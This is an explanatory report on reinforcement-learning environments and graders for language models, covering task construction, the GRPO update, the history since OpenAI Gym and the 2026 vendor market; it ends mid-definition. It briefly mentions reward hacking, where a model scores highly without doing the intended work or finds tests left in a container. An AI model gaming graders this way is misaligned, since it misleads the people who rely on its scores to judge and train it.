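# Reinforcement learning environments and graders as stores of AI post-training know-how

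## What a training environment and a grader are

A training environment is software in which a language model can act, such as a code repository with a command line, a copy of a spreadsheet program, or an imitation of a booking site. A grader is the code, or sometimes a second model, that scores what the model did there. Since 2024, AI labs have built and bought large numbers of both, because a model can improve at a task by making many scored attempts, without being shown the right answer. Environments and graders consist mostly of files, which anyone with access can copy. This raises commercial and security questions about how much of a lab's ability to make capable models is contained in these files, compared with its pretraining code, and how easily another party could buy, copy or steal them. The answers depend on what the files contain and how training uses them.

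### From pretraining to verifiable rewards

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The result is called the base model, and all later training is called post-training. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples of good responses and trains the model to reproduce them. In RL, the model instead generates its own attempts, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the better-scoring attempts more probable.

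In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's preferences between answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open post-training project, replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer. The function gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. The report named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and presented it as a simplified form of several earlier ones. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) lists the usual checks: comparing final answers for mathematics, running tests for code, and parsing structured output. Where no such check exists, a judge model can score the answer against a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria.

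### Environment, task and harness

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for the research institute Epoch AI. They define an environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do, such as a file system or the state of a simulated application. A task is one objective within the environment, made of a prompt and a grader that decides whether, or how far, the model met the objective. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task.

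*ClawLoop* (2026), a paper on agents that improve through their own attempts, formally defines a task as a tuple ⟨p, s₀, A, F, V⟩. Here p is the prompt, s₀ is the starting state of the workspace (files, variables, installed tools), A is the set of actions, F is a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, and V is a verifier that maps a state to 0 or 1. A rollout is a sequence s₀, a₁, s₁, …, a_T, s_T, in which the model picks each action given the prompt and everything that has happened so far.

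Under this definition, V evaluates a state without considering the steps that led to it. This is convenient but sometimes gives the wrong result. AI Engineer's reference guide *RL environments & simulators* notes that the final-state check in τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark, can pass an agent that never obtained a required confirmation from the user. To check for the confirmation, a grader must also read the record of events.

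The harness is the software between the model and the environment. It connects the model to its tools and manages its context while it works. In *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, the harness covers model calls, the system prompt, tool calls and error handling. Sources use these terms differently. *ClawLoop* uses "harness" for the sandbox itself, and Barber and Denain found the line between "environment" and "task" just as unclear; in traditional RL theory, the reward function is part of the environment and a task is only a starting state.

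### One coding task taken apart

The clearest example comes from coding. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) published 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, which their software extracted from the history of public GitHub projects. The tasks come from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, and the issues (usually bug reports) that those changes resolved.

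The software splits each change into a test patch, which contains the edits to test files, and a solution patch, which contains all other edits and serves as the reference solution. It then packs the project into a Docker image, a bundle of the source code and every library the project needs. A machine can repeatedly start identical containers from this image without downloading anything. The code in the image is from a fixed commit, a recorded version of the project, just before the fix.

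To build the grader, the software then runs the project's full test suite twice, first with only the test patch applied and then with the solution patch added. Tests that fail in the first run and pass in the second are the fail-to-pass tests, which capture the bug. Tests that pass both times are the pass-to-pass tests, which guard against a repair that breaks something else. Badertdinov and colleagues keep a task only if it has at least one fail-to-pass test, three language models each rate the issue text as clear enough to work from, and the test results stay the same over three reruns. The last condition is important because tests that fail at random make the rewards random too.

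During an attempt, the model receives roughly what a maintainer of the project would have had. For the older benchmark SWE-bench, Epoch AI describes this as the issue text and the codebase before the fix. The model can search files, edit them and run commands through the harness. When it stops, the grader runs the tests and a small parser turns the raw log into a list of passes and failures. The reward is often all or nothing. For example, *SWE-World* (2026), which uses a language model to predict the test results instead of running the tests in a real container, gives a reward of 1 if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and 0 otherwise.

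A task also comes with a record of its difficulty and its defects. Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven models three times each on 300 of their tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 25.2% on a single attempt, and the open model gpt-oss-120b solved 8.8%. They used these runs to define labels for known defects, such as a test that requires a function name not given in the issue, and had a model apply the labels to the whole collection. Within three attempts, GLM 4.7 solved 34% of tasks in a sample labelled clean and 6% in a sample labelled defective. Many of the failures in the second sample were presumably due more to the task than to the model. The labels are therefore useful in themselves, because a lab that trained on such tasks without knowing about the defects would sometimes penalise correct work.

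Good tasks are scarce, though raw material is abundant. Out of 29.5 million pull requests, 583,809 passed the first filters, and only 41,349 of those yielded a working container with a fail-to-pass test. Most of the loss at that last step comes from the difficulty of getting other people's software to install and run.

### A copied office application

A coding environment commonly holds a single task, because setting up a repository takes little work. A simulated application, such as the clones of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal that Barber and Denain give as examples, might support hundreds of tasks, such as building a pivot table of revenue by region or finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. The work goes into building the application and its data, after which each further task needs only another prompt and another check.

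That further task can take very little work to create. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a language model writes both the task and a short validation program. One task is to sort a list of apartments by price and report the name and price of the first. The program sorts the list itself, which shows that the task is feasible, and takes the answer the grader will require from the result.

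*kw-bench* (2026), a benchmark that simulates tax and accounting work, separates the simulated office from the program that generates it. The model works in a container with an inbox, filed tax returns and extracts from the business software SAP. The generator builds these files from a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, so the same seed reproduces the same files byte for byte. In one of several variants, the company filed everything correctly and the model should leave the returns alone. The generator, the seed and the answers stay out of the container until grading starts. The generator is more valuable than the container, because someone who copied only the container would have a single exercise without its answers.

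Graders for such work can also give partial credit. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a small public environment in which the model diagnoses a broken training job from its configuration and logs. The grader recomputes the correct values and gives separate credit for the fault, the intermediate quantities and the corrected settings. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives partial rewards because its tasks can take hours, and a single pass-or-fail result at the end would not show how far a model got.

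### One training step

Bay and Yearick call group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) the workhorse of current training on verifiable rewards. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model under training.) One step runs as follows. The software picks a task and has the current model attempt it several times. The grader gives each attempt a reward. The software then computes, for each attempt, a number called the advantage:

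advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Finally it updates the weights, making attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less so.

Suppose the model attempts a coding task eight times and two attempts pass. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. When k out of G attempts pass, the standard deviation of pass/fail rewards is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √12/8, or about 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, so each of the two passing attempts is reinforced more strongly than each of the six failing attempts is discouraged. The exact values depend on how the standard deviation is computed, as *OR Else* (2026) notes about the method in general. Dividing the sum of squared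 deviations by seven instead of eight would give about +1.62 and −0.54.

Every token in an attempt (a token is a word or a fragment of one) receives the same advantage, so when an attempt passes, the software raises the probability of every pointless detour as well as the decisive edit. The method still works because it compares passing attempts with failing ones. Bay and Yearick prove that the update for a task points from the average failing attempt towards the average passing one, so whatever the two groups have in common cancels out. *DeepSeekMath* also discourages large changes to the model. It removes any benefit from pushing a token's probability beyond a narrow band around its old value, and it applies a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

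GRPO was attractive in 2024 because it needed fewer computing resources than the established algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second network of comparable size to estimate how well an attempt should go; GRPO uses the group average instead. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with 64 attempts at each question, from a pool of about 144,000 questions, but its rewards came from a learned reward model. *Tulu 3* used a checking function but trained with PPO. The combination of GRPO and a checking function, which Bay and Yearick describe as standard, came later.

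Dividing by the standard deviation also determines how much each task counts. Bay and Yearick show that for pass/fail rewards, the strength of a task's update equals the standard deviation. It is 0.433 when two of eight attempts pass, 0.5 when half pass, and zero when all eight get the same result, in which case the model learns nothing from the task. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division, so the strength becomes the square of the standard deviation, about 0.19 for two passes in eight and 0.25 for an even split. The harder task then has 75% of the weight of the evenly split one, compared with 87% under GRPO. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which all attempts get the same result.

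Anyone can read this algorithm, which takes up about a page. A lab has to supply the tasks and graders itself, along with the model and the infrastructure to run it all.

### Three uses of the same environment

Environments and graders are mainly used for reinforcement learning. One employee of an environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for this use outnumber requests for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one. A benchmark has the same setup but doesn't update the model's weights. The model attempts the tasks, the grader scores the attempts, and somebody publishes the share that passed. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a well-known example, a human-validated selection of repair tasks from Python projects. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped check the tasks, with three reviewing each one.

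The remaining use is to produce worked examples for supervised fine-tuning. A lab has a model attempt the tasks and trains on the rollouts that the grader accepts. One good rollout is enough, whereas GRPO needs several attempts with different outcomes, so fine-tuning suits tasks where success is easy to produce but either attempts vary little or a reliable grader is hard to build. A startup founder told Barber and Denain that trailing labs tend to use fine-tuning because large-scale RL is difficult to get running. A lab can also use the same environments for both methods. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), on a coding model, reports using 3,846 containers for the initial fine-tuning and again for the RL that followed.

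Worked examples are a weaker asset than the environment that produced them, because a fixed set reflects only the model that generated it, while a lab can use the environment to produce new examples with each later model. A small experiment in *DeepSeekMath* suggests why this matters. It compared two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers. One used answers sampled once from the starting model, and the other kept sampling new answers from the model as it trained. The two performed about equally well early on, but the second did clearly better later, when the model had changed more from its starting point. The experiment covered only one small model and two mathematics benchmarks.

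### What the files hold and what they leave out

Harbor is an open framework for packaging tasks and running agents on them. Its *Overview* defines a task as a directory with a fixed layout, and Meridian Labs' *Task Format* describes the directory's parts.

| File | Content | Role |
|---|---|---|
| instruction.md | The prompt | The model receives it at the start |
| task.toml | Metadata, time limits, processor and memory allowances | The framework applies it to each run |
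| environment/Dockerfile | Recipe for the container | The model acts inside the result |
| solution/solve.sh | Reference solution (optional) | Builders use it to check the task |
| tests/test.sh | The grader | It runs after the attempt and writes a number to a reward file |

Builders can test such a directory before any model trains on it. In *FACET* (2026), a pipeline that generates command-line tasks, the grader first runs in a clean container before the task is solved and must return 0. It then runs in another clean container after the reference solution and must return 1. If either check fails, the pipeline repairs the faulty part and starts over, for at most five rounds. These checks catch a grader that accepts everything or rejects everything, but they cannot catch one that rejects a correct answer its builder did not think of. As AI Engineer points out, a reference solution shows one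 way to solve the task, and there may be others.

A complete suite contains thousands of these directories, along with the built images, data generators and their seeds, log parsers, rubrics and prompts for judge models, defect labels, pass rates for each model on each task it has been run on, stored rollouts, and the harness code. The images take up most of the storage. Those of *SWE-rebench V2* occupy 26.36 tebibytes, or about 0.9 gigabytes per task on average, though the recipes that build them are short text files. All of this is recorded in files, and a copy works as well as the original for anyone who can run it.

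Tacit know-how is the skill that people used to make the files but did not write into them. For example, *SWE-Compass* (2025), a coding benchmark, reports that about 2% of the containers generated automatically from real projects' configuration files worked. Thirty experts then read the build logs, diagnosed the failures and fixed them, until about 4,000 images ran. The images contain the fixes but not the experts' skill at finding them, so a party that obtained the images would have working environments but be no better at repairing other broken ones.

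Barber and Denain's interviews point to more skills of this kind. One founder said that "domain knowledge and expert level prompting" matter more than machine-learning skills for creating tasks. Others mentioned knowing how people really use a tool, sensing what current models can almost do, and supervising contractors who may be passing off a language model's work as their own. Making a grader robust to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended work, takes many rounds of revision. The final version may not show why the earlier ones failed.

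Some tacit know-how does later get written down or built into tools, however. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* explains that the designers changed the task format so that its structure prevents common errors that builders once had to remember to avoid, such as copying the tests into the container image, where a model could find them. Badertdinov and colleagues published the instructions for the agent that installs each project. These include a rule to clear or ignore cached test results so that the tests always run afresh, presumably because cached results had caused problems before. Their agent got about one in five repositories working on a single attempt. This rate is not directly comparable with the one in *SWE-Compass*, which covers different projects, but a prompted agent can now do part of what thirty experts did by hand in 2025, for the price of the model calls.

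In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed RL runs, Verma (2026) complains that published papers leave out failures and that no single paper gives the order in which to try things. That order is to fine-tune first, then give partial credit if every reward is zero, then tie the other rewards to correctness once the model starts to exploit them. His book records much of this for runs on one or a few processors. A large lab's internal notes and run logs, which are also files, probably do the same for larger runs.

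## From open environments to a private market

AI labs used to give their environments away. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) introduced a free Python library of Atari games, simulated robots and small control problems, all of which a program could operate with the same two commands. `reset` puts the environment in a starting state and returns the first observation, such as the pixels of a game screen. `step` takes one action and returns the next observation, a reward, a flag that shows whether the episode is over, and some diagnostic information. To run an episode, a training program calls `reset` once and then `step` until the flag changes. The environment computed the reward itself, so the environment and grader were a single piece of software.

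To compare algorithms and check each other's results, researchers needed a common collection of environments that any lab could run. In supervised learning, contest organisers can hide the right answers to a test set. RL had no practical equivalent, because running everyone's code on unseen environments would have taken too much computing. A researcher could therefore tune an algorithm to do well on the known environments and little else. Brockman and colleagues asked users to publish their code along with their scores, so that others could judge whether this had happened. They also gave each environment a version number, so that nobody would mistakenly compare results from different versions. Any change to CartPole-v0, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, would produce CartPole-v1.

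### Universe and the handover of Gym

OpenAI's *Universe* (December 2016) announced about a thousand more environments. The agent saw a screen and used a virtual keyboard and mouse, so almost any program that people use could become an environment. The release included 80 small browser tasks, from clicking a particular button to replying to a message in a mock email client, which were forerunners of today's simulated offices. OpenAI had also begun work on a flight-booking task that ran on saved copies of real websites. Electronic Arts, Microsoft Studios, Valve and others gave OpenAI permission to use their games, and OpenAI invited more owners to do the same.

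Graders were already scarcer than environments. Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games in the release had a reward function. Many games displayed a score, but each stored it differently, so OpenAI built a neural network to read the number off the screen.

In *Issue 19* of his newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, called environments and computation AI's "new strategic battleground", in place of fixed datasets (Clark, 2016). He expected that a lab's ability to obtain and create many rich environments would matter most. His examples were platforms that Facebook, DeepMind and Microsoft had developed around games such as StarCraft and Minecraft, and he was pleased that DeepMind planned to release the code of its own simulated world. These companies probably had little to lose by sharing, since none of them was selling an agent that played StarCraft.

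OpenAI did not maintain either project for long. It deprecated Universe in favour of a later library, Retro. Gym had no active maintainer by late 2020, and in early 2021 OpenAI handed it to a group of volunteers. Farama Foundation (2022), the nonprofit that grew out of this group, announced a successor, Gymnasium. By then users had installed Gym more than 43 million times and more than 32,000 projects on GitHub relied on it, although the volunteers had found that it often would not install correctly.

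*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a correction to Gym's interface. Gym did not clearly distinguish an episode that ended because the agent had succeeded or failed from one that ended because time ran out. Many algorithms estimate how much reward still lies ahead. After a true ending that reward is zero, but after a time limit the algorithm should use its estimate for the state the agent had reached. Gymnasium therefore signals the two endings separately.

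### The environment becomes an input to a product

Environments became more valuable commercially after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics exam on a single attempt, compared with 12% for its predecessor GPT-4o, and that performance kept improving with more computing for RL. A lab that wanted to use more computing for RL now needed more problems for its model to attempt, and Barber and Denain point out that the extra computing is largely wasted without varied, high-quality tasks. The announcement did not describe the training problems or the graders, and it listed competitive advantage among OpenAI's reasons for hiding the raw text in which o1 reasons before it answers.

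Training then moved from mathematics and code into products that use a computer. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* presented a system that searches the web and writes reports, trained with the same RL methods as o1 on tasks that required a browser and Python. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it had trained codex-1, the model behind its coding agent, on real-world coding tasks "in a variety of environments". Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI bought hundreds of copied websites for ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites on a user's behalf.

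Universe was built on much the same idea eight years earlier, but its agents started from random behaviour and rarely earned a reward on some browser tasks, so OpenAI had to train them to imitate human demonstrations instead. A pretrained language model can read the instruction and sometimes succeed on the first try, which is probably why RL on office software became practical only later.

Mathematics tasks are easy to make, but one founder interviewed by Barber and Denain found that they transfer less well to other skills, and another interviewee thought their share might be shrinking. Interviewees also said that coding tasks were expanding from repairing a single repository to imitating a programmer's whole working day, with a code editor, GitHub and an issue tracker. Several expected strong growth in office tasks, such as those involving expense reports and customer records.

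In 2016 researchers shared environments because they used them to test algorithms, and the tests were only fair if everyone had the same ones. By 2025 the main algorithms were public, so that reason had gone, and a lab that published its environments would have given competitors the means to train their models in the same skills.

### Who builds environments in 2026

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026. Almost all were at the earliest stage of funding, with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Most kept their environments closed and supplied them to labs under exclusive contracts. They also tended to specialise. Mechanize, for instance, focused on software engineering, and HUD on tools that turn existing software into an environment.

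Halluminate, which specialises in finance, tests models on financial work to find out where they fail, then builds environments that train for those failures (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). Its August benchmark had 88 tasks, which practising deal professionals wrote from anonymised private-equity transactions. In one, the model had to mark up a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, while the terms of the deal kept changing. The best of seven models averaged 51% across the benchmark. The chief executive of the nine-person company says that four of the five leading closed-model labs in the United States are paying customers, and that annualised revenue is in the middle eight figures. If he is right, a very small team can supply most of the leading American labs, but Shao cites no customer who confirms it.

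Other funding rounds in 2026 were of similar size. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the investors. Individual researchers from the same three companies invested in Halluminate. Plato, which builds simulated jobs, raised $16 million from investors including Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). These investors are well placed to know what labs want to buy, but some may also influence what their employers buy, so their investment is weaker evidence of quality than it looks.

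Much more revenue goes to companies that began by supplying people. Mercor, Surge, Turing and Handshake sold labs the work of human experts who wrote, labelled or judged answers, and now sell environments too. One founder told Barber and Denain that these companies' main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than a lab could hire. According to Shao, Scale AI, an older company of the same type, said in February that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments. These companies also buy specialist firms. Deeptune, which makes simulated workplaces, raised $43 million in March 2026 and agreed to join Mercor in July. Mercor's founder had already invested in Deeptune (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*).

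This business differs from selling software because much of the revenue goes to contractors, as Mercor's accounts show. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays figures from a financial document that The Information obtained. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from developers of AI models. Contractors receive roughly two-thirds of revenue, which would leave Mercor some $200 million. The $2 billion in annual revenue that the company advertises is its June revenue multiplied by twelve. That figure includes all of Mercor's work for AI developers, such as human evaluation of answers, so it does not measure the market for environments. Investors nevertheless valued Mercor at $20 billion in November, twice its October 2025 valuation, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training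 Platform* (2026).

### Why labs bring the work in-house

Mercor depends on a few large customers, which is a risk because those customers can also build environments themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. Labs that build their own environments avoid paying a vendor's margin and keep their training priorities confidential. In some fields, especially AI research, they also have better experts than any vendor.

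Several labs stopped giving Scale AI work after Meta absorbed most of the company, because Meta might have learned which data they wanted most. Confidentiality matters even if no environment leaks, because a lab's orders reveal where its models are weak and what it plans to improve.

Labs differ in how they combine outside vendors with in-house experts, according to Kourabi and Patel, who present much of their account as their own belief. OpenAI bought from fewer vendors than Anthropic but spent more on data overall. It was building its own team of human experts to rely less on outside firms, while xAI had hired such experts directly from the start. Anthropic worked with more than a dozen vendors and was often a new company's first customer. Kourabi and Patel think it wanted many competing suppliers so that prices would fall. Anthropic required most of its vendors to use particular sandbox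 software and advised some on how to build environments. Such advice passes some of the lab's know-how to companies that may later serve its rivals.

Software companies know their products' features and edge cases better than an outsider who copies the interface. Barber and Denain mention partnerships between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and between OpenAI and the commerce companies Shopify and Stripe. They think these partners probably help create environments or tasks, though the details are not public. Google does not need a partner for office work because it owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail and can see how people use them. It has also tightened limits on automated access to products such as Gmail, which makes them harder for others to copy.

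### Buying the contents of real companies

A copied email program is of little use for training without realistic email in it. Vendors can invent the messages, but they increasingly buy them. Micro1, a data company that sells labs a mock holding company for agents to work in, announced in October 2026 that it would spend $1 billion over twelve months on other companies' internal records. According to Inc. Russia, citing Business Insider, it pays between $100,000 and $2 million for the data of a medium-sized company. The recruitment firm VanHack sold it Slack messages, internal documents and customer records. Micro1 removes private information from some of the records it buys and licenses them to labs as data. In other cases it freezes a company's records at a certain date and delivers them as a simulation, where the model takes up work already in progress.

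Companies that have closed are another source. Jacobs reports in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* that SimpleClosure, which winds up failed start-ups, arranged nearly 100 sales in a year for $10,000 to $100,000 each. Futurism's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* puts the total paid to founders at over $1 million. Unless the real total was much higher, most sales must have been near the bottom of the range. Kourabi and Patel believe that some buyers acquire defunct start-ups just for a private code repository. Its history of fixes and tests can be turned into coding tasks, as *SWE-rebench V2* does with public projects, and models are less likely to have seen the code during pretraining.

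The largest known archive, with about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, belonged to Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. Google won an auction for the airline's data in August with a bid of $10 million, and Micro1 later offered $12.5 million, according to the newsletter *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work*. More than 120 members of Congress then asked Google and Spirit to protect former employees' privacy, according to IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI*. Google said it did not want personal information and that an independent party would remove or anonymise it. Micro1's chief executive concedes that anonymisation is not foolproof, according to Small (2026), in *Don't Delete Your Old Slack*. Ownership can also be doubtful. An employee of Surge told Business Insider that a group had offered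 him a large company's code for millions of dollars, apparently without the right to sell it.

These purchases show that buyers will pay for realistic surroundings that nobody can collect from the open web. But an archive of records contains no prompts or graders, so somebody who understands the work still has to decide what the model should do with it and what counts as success.

The size of the whole market is uncertain. The research firm Gartner expects spending on data for AI to grow from under $1 billion in 2025 to $6.48 billion in 2027. But Scale AI alone had revenue of over $1.4 billion in 2024, and Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. Gartner presumably counts a narrower category, so its forecast is more useful for judging the market's growth than its size.

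### What remains open

Some companies still publish environments. The start-up Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, a public collection that it hopes will become the main place to find them. Environments there use its open library, called verifiers, and run without Docker containers, which makes them lighter to run. Prime Intellect also offers bounties for new environments, which have included versions of well-known benchmarks, questions from textbooks, and a research task in which the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. Publishing environments has not deterred investors. Futurism reports a valuation of around $1 billion for Prime Intellect, about the same as for Fleet, another environment start-up.

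Larger companies contribute too. Meta and Hugging Face started OpenEnv, which uses Gym's `reset` and `step` commands for environments that language models can work in. NVIDIA publishes NeMo Gym, a library for building environments and collecting rollouts from them.

Public collections are strongest where the raw material was already public, as with benchmarks, textbooks and open-source code. In coding they are large even by a lab's standards. *SWE-rebench V2* alone has more tasks than the 24,667 that, according to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek took from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, though the two sets may differ widely in difficulty and grader quality. Office work has no comparable public collection, because exclusive contracts cover most of the simulated companies and their expert-written graders. Labs reveal even less about the environments they build themselves. OpenAI's system card for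 *Deep research* mentions new browsing datasets created for the product and the skills the model learned from them, such as searching, clicking and reading files, but OpenAI has not released the datasets.

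## The case that environments hold a lab's post-training know-how

Labs pay large sums for environments and often insist on exclusive rights to them. One explanation is that environments, more than training code, contain what a lab has learned about making its models useful. Several people have each made part of this argument, and many of them sell environments.

In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the transcript of a 2026 talk, Brendan Foody, who runs Mercor, names compute, algorithms and datasets as the pillars of a company's AI strategy and calls data "often the most differentiating factor". Sequoia used "moat" in the title to describe environments, while Foody used it for the advantage of companies that train and own their models.

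Mechanize, which also sells environments, published several essays on the subject in 2025, each ending with an invitation to apply for an engineering job there. In one of them, *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue that experts' tacit knowledge is "now the bottleneck" to progress.

Two supporters of the view are researchers, not vendors. Barber and Denain cite Kevin Lu for the claim that scaling up environments is one of the key challenges for further progress. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in an August 2025 post that internet text mattered most for pretraining and written conversations for supervised fine-tuning, and that environments now matter most for RL (reproduced in *Bluesky Thread*, Kellogg, 2025). A model in an environment can act and see the result, so it may do better than it would by imitating experts. But Karpathy also called himself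 "bearish on reinforcement learning specifically" and said he distrusted reward functions, so he supports the case for environments more than the case for graders. He has since joined Anthropic's pretraining team, according to commenters citing Axios in *I've joined Anthropic* (dmarcos, 2026), so he presumably thinks pretraining can still improve.

### Public algorithms and private tasks

The main training algorithms are public. NVIDIA publishes ready-made GRPO configurations for open models with up to 397 billion parameters, and Prime Intellect publishes its training software. In AI Engineer's *RL Environments at Scale* (2025), Prime Intellect's Will Brown shows a single command that installs the environment the user names and starts training. If any competent team can run these algorithms, they alone cannot explain why some labs' models are better. Critics reply that labs also have unpublished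 skill in running large training jobs.

Kourabi and Patel claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all on the base model of GPT-4o, so that 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. This is their claim rather than OpenAI's, and they add that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from larger pretraining runs. In his review of 2025, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Karpathy similarly describes an industry in which models stayed about the same size while RL runs became much longer.

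However, a longer run uses more computing as well as more tasks, so these observations do not show which caused the gains. Qwen, a lab at the Chinese company Alibaba rather than a vendor, has addressed this question more directly. The Decoder reports that the Qwen team attributes Qwen3.5's improvement over Qwen3 to a much larger RL phase, in which it systematically increased the variety and difficulty of the environments. But Qwen3.5 also had more training data, and the team did not publish a comparison that separates the effect of the data from that of the RL phase.

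### What a model practises

This view holds only if the choice of tasks determines which skills improve. Besiroglu and colleagues compare AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, with GPT-3. AlphaGo Zero used more computing power but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to training data. The two systems also differed in many other ways, so the comparison illustrates the claim but is weak evidence for it.

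*Echoverse* (2026), a Microsoft technical report, describes simulated web applications for training a 9-billion-parameter model. Training on shallow simulations reduced the model's accuracy on one live site from 80% to 75%, whereas training on deeper simulations of the same kind raised it to 85%. In another case, repairing one environment more than doubled the score of the model trained on it, from 16.2% to 38.5%. A larger model served as the teacher, so the environments were not the only source of what the small model learned, but the gain from the repair is hard to explain if environments are interchangeable.

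Vendors report gains of this size from their own products. Foody told a Sequoia Capital audience that training the open model GLM 4.7 on 1,800 Mercor tasks, with about $500,000 of computing, raised its score in corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%. Surge AI trained an open model on its simulated office tasks. The model's score rose by 17.3 percentage points on Surge's own held-out tasks but by only 9.6, 5.3 and 3.5 points on three outside benchmarks, so only part of the gain carried over to other kinds of tasks.

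Mechanize accepts this limit and concludes that labs need far more tasks. Its estimate in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) starts from DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model that trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need about six years of continuous work to solve them. R1's RL used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A run a thousand times larger, comparable with pretraining at a leading lab, would need a thousand times as many tasks if the lab repeated each task as often as DeepSeek did. That is about 6,000 years of human work, which Barnett and colleagues round to the order of 10,000. Pretraining needed a similar amount of human writing, which was already on the internet, but someone has to make most RL tasks, and a competitor cannot download them.

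Their proposed solution is to have models rebuild existing programs, with a grader that checks whether the copy behaves exactly like the original. Public software could supply many such tasks. This somewhat weakens the case for expert knowledge, because the know-how would then lie mostly in writing thorough tests, which they say still takes substantial engineering, and less in a professional's sense of good work.

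### An expert's judgement in executable form

That sense matters most when there is no original to compare the work against. Foody's example is a slide deck. Whoever writes the grader has to think of perhaps ten different good decks and dozens of possible mistakes. He compares the resulting grader to a professor's rubric for marking essays.

Mercor has published a legal environment for which lawyers from large firms outlined a scenario based on a real project, including the emails and files it would have produced. Models helped fill in the documents. In one task, the model has to compare two companies' maximum total liability under a particular statute, and a rubric scores the answer. To check such rubrics, Mercor runs about ten attempts by the model that a customer wants to improve, then uses automated checks and human reviewers to see whether the scores match the quality of the work. After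 that, the grader can score any number of attempts without a lawyer.

Foody writes in *Welcome to The Era of Evals* (2025) that environments "codify knowledge and goals for agents". In *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine* (2025), he compares filing one tax return with teaching a model to file them all, so that the expert does the work once and the model applies it indefinitely. On Conversations with Tyler, in *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, he gave the same reason for paying some poets $150 an hour.

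The best argument for this view is that people can often recognise good work without being able to explain how to do it. If an expert can build that judgement into a grader, RL can find a method that nobody has written down. The argument is weaker for rubrics than for tests, because an expert writing a rubric has to state the criteria, and any they cannot put into words are lost.

Foody also says that labs cannot rely on a model to write the rubrics, because a leading model asked to write criteria for its own mistakes might get half of them right, which is too unreliable for training. He makes exceptions for mathematics, some code, and cases where a weaker model learns from tasks that a stronger one wrote.

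Rubrics also record the faults of particular models. In one Mercor project, 100 people looked for mistakes by a leading agent and wrote rubrics to score them. Six months later, only 20 of them could still find any. Mercor then added more tools, along with tasks that would take a person over ten hours, and all 100 could contribute again. A suite built this way contains professional standards, which change slowly, and a record of what models could not do when it was written.

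### Transferable capability

To compare environments with other artifacts, one needs a measure of what a copy would be worth to someone else. The transferable capability of an artifact is the improvement that a second lab could obtain from it, given that lab's own base model and compute:

transferable capability = performance with the artifact − performance without it

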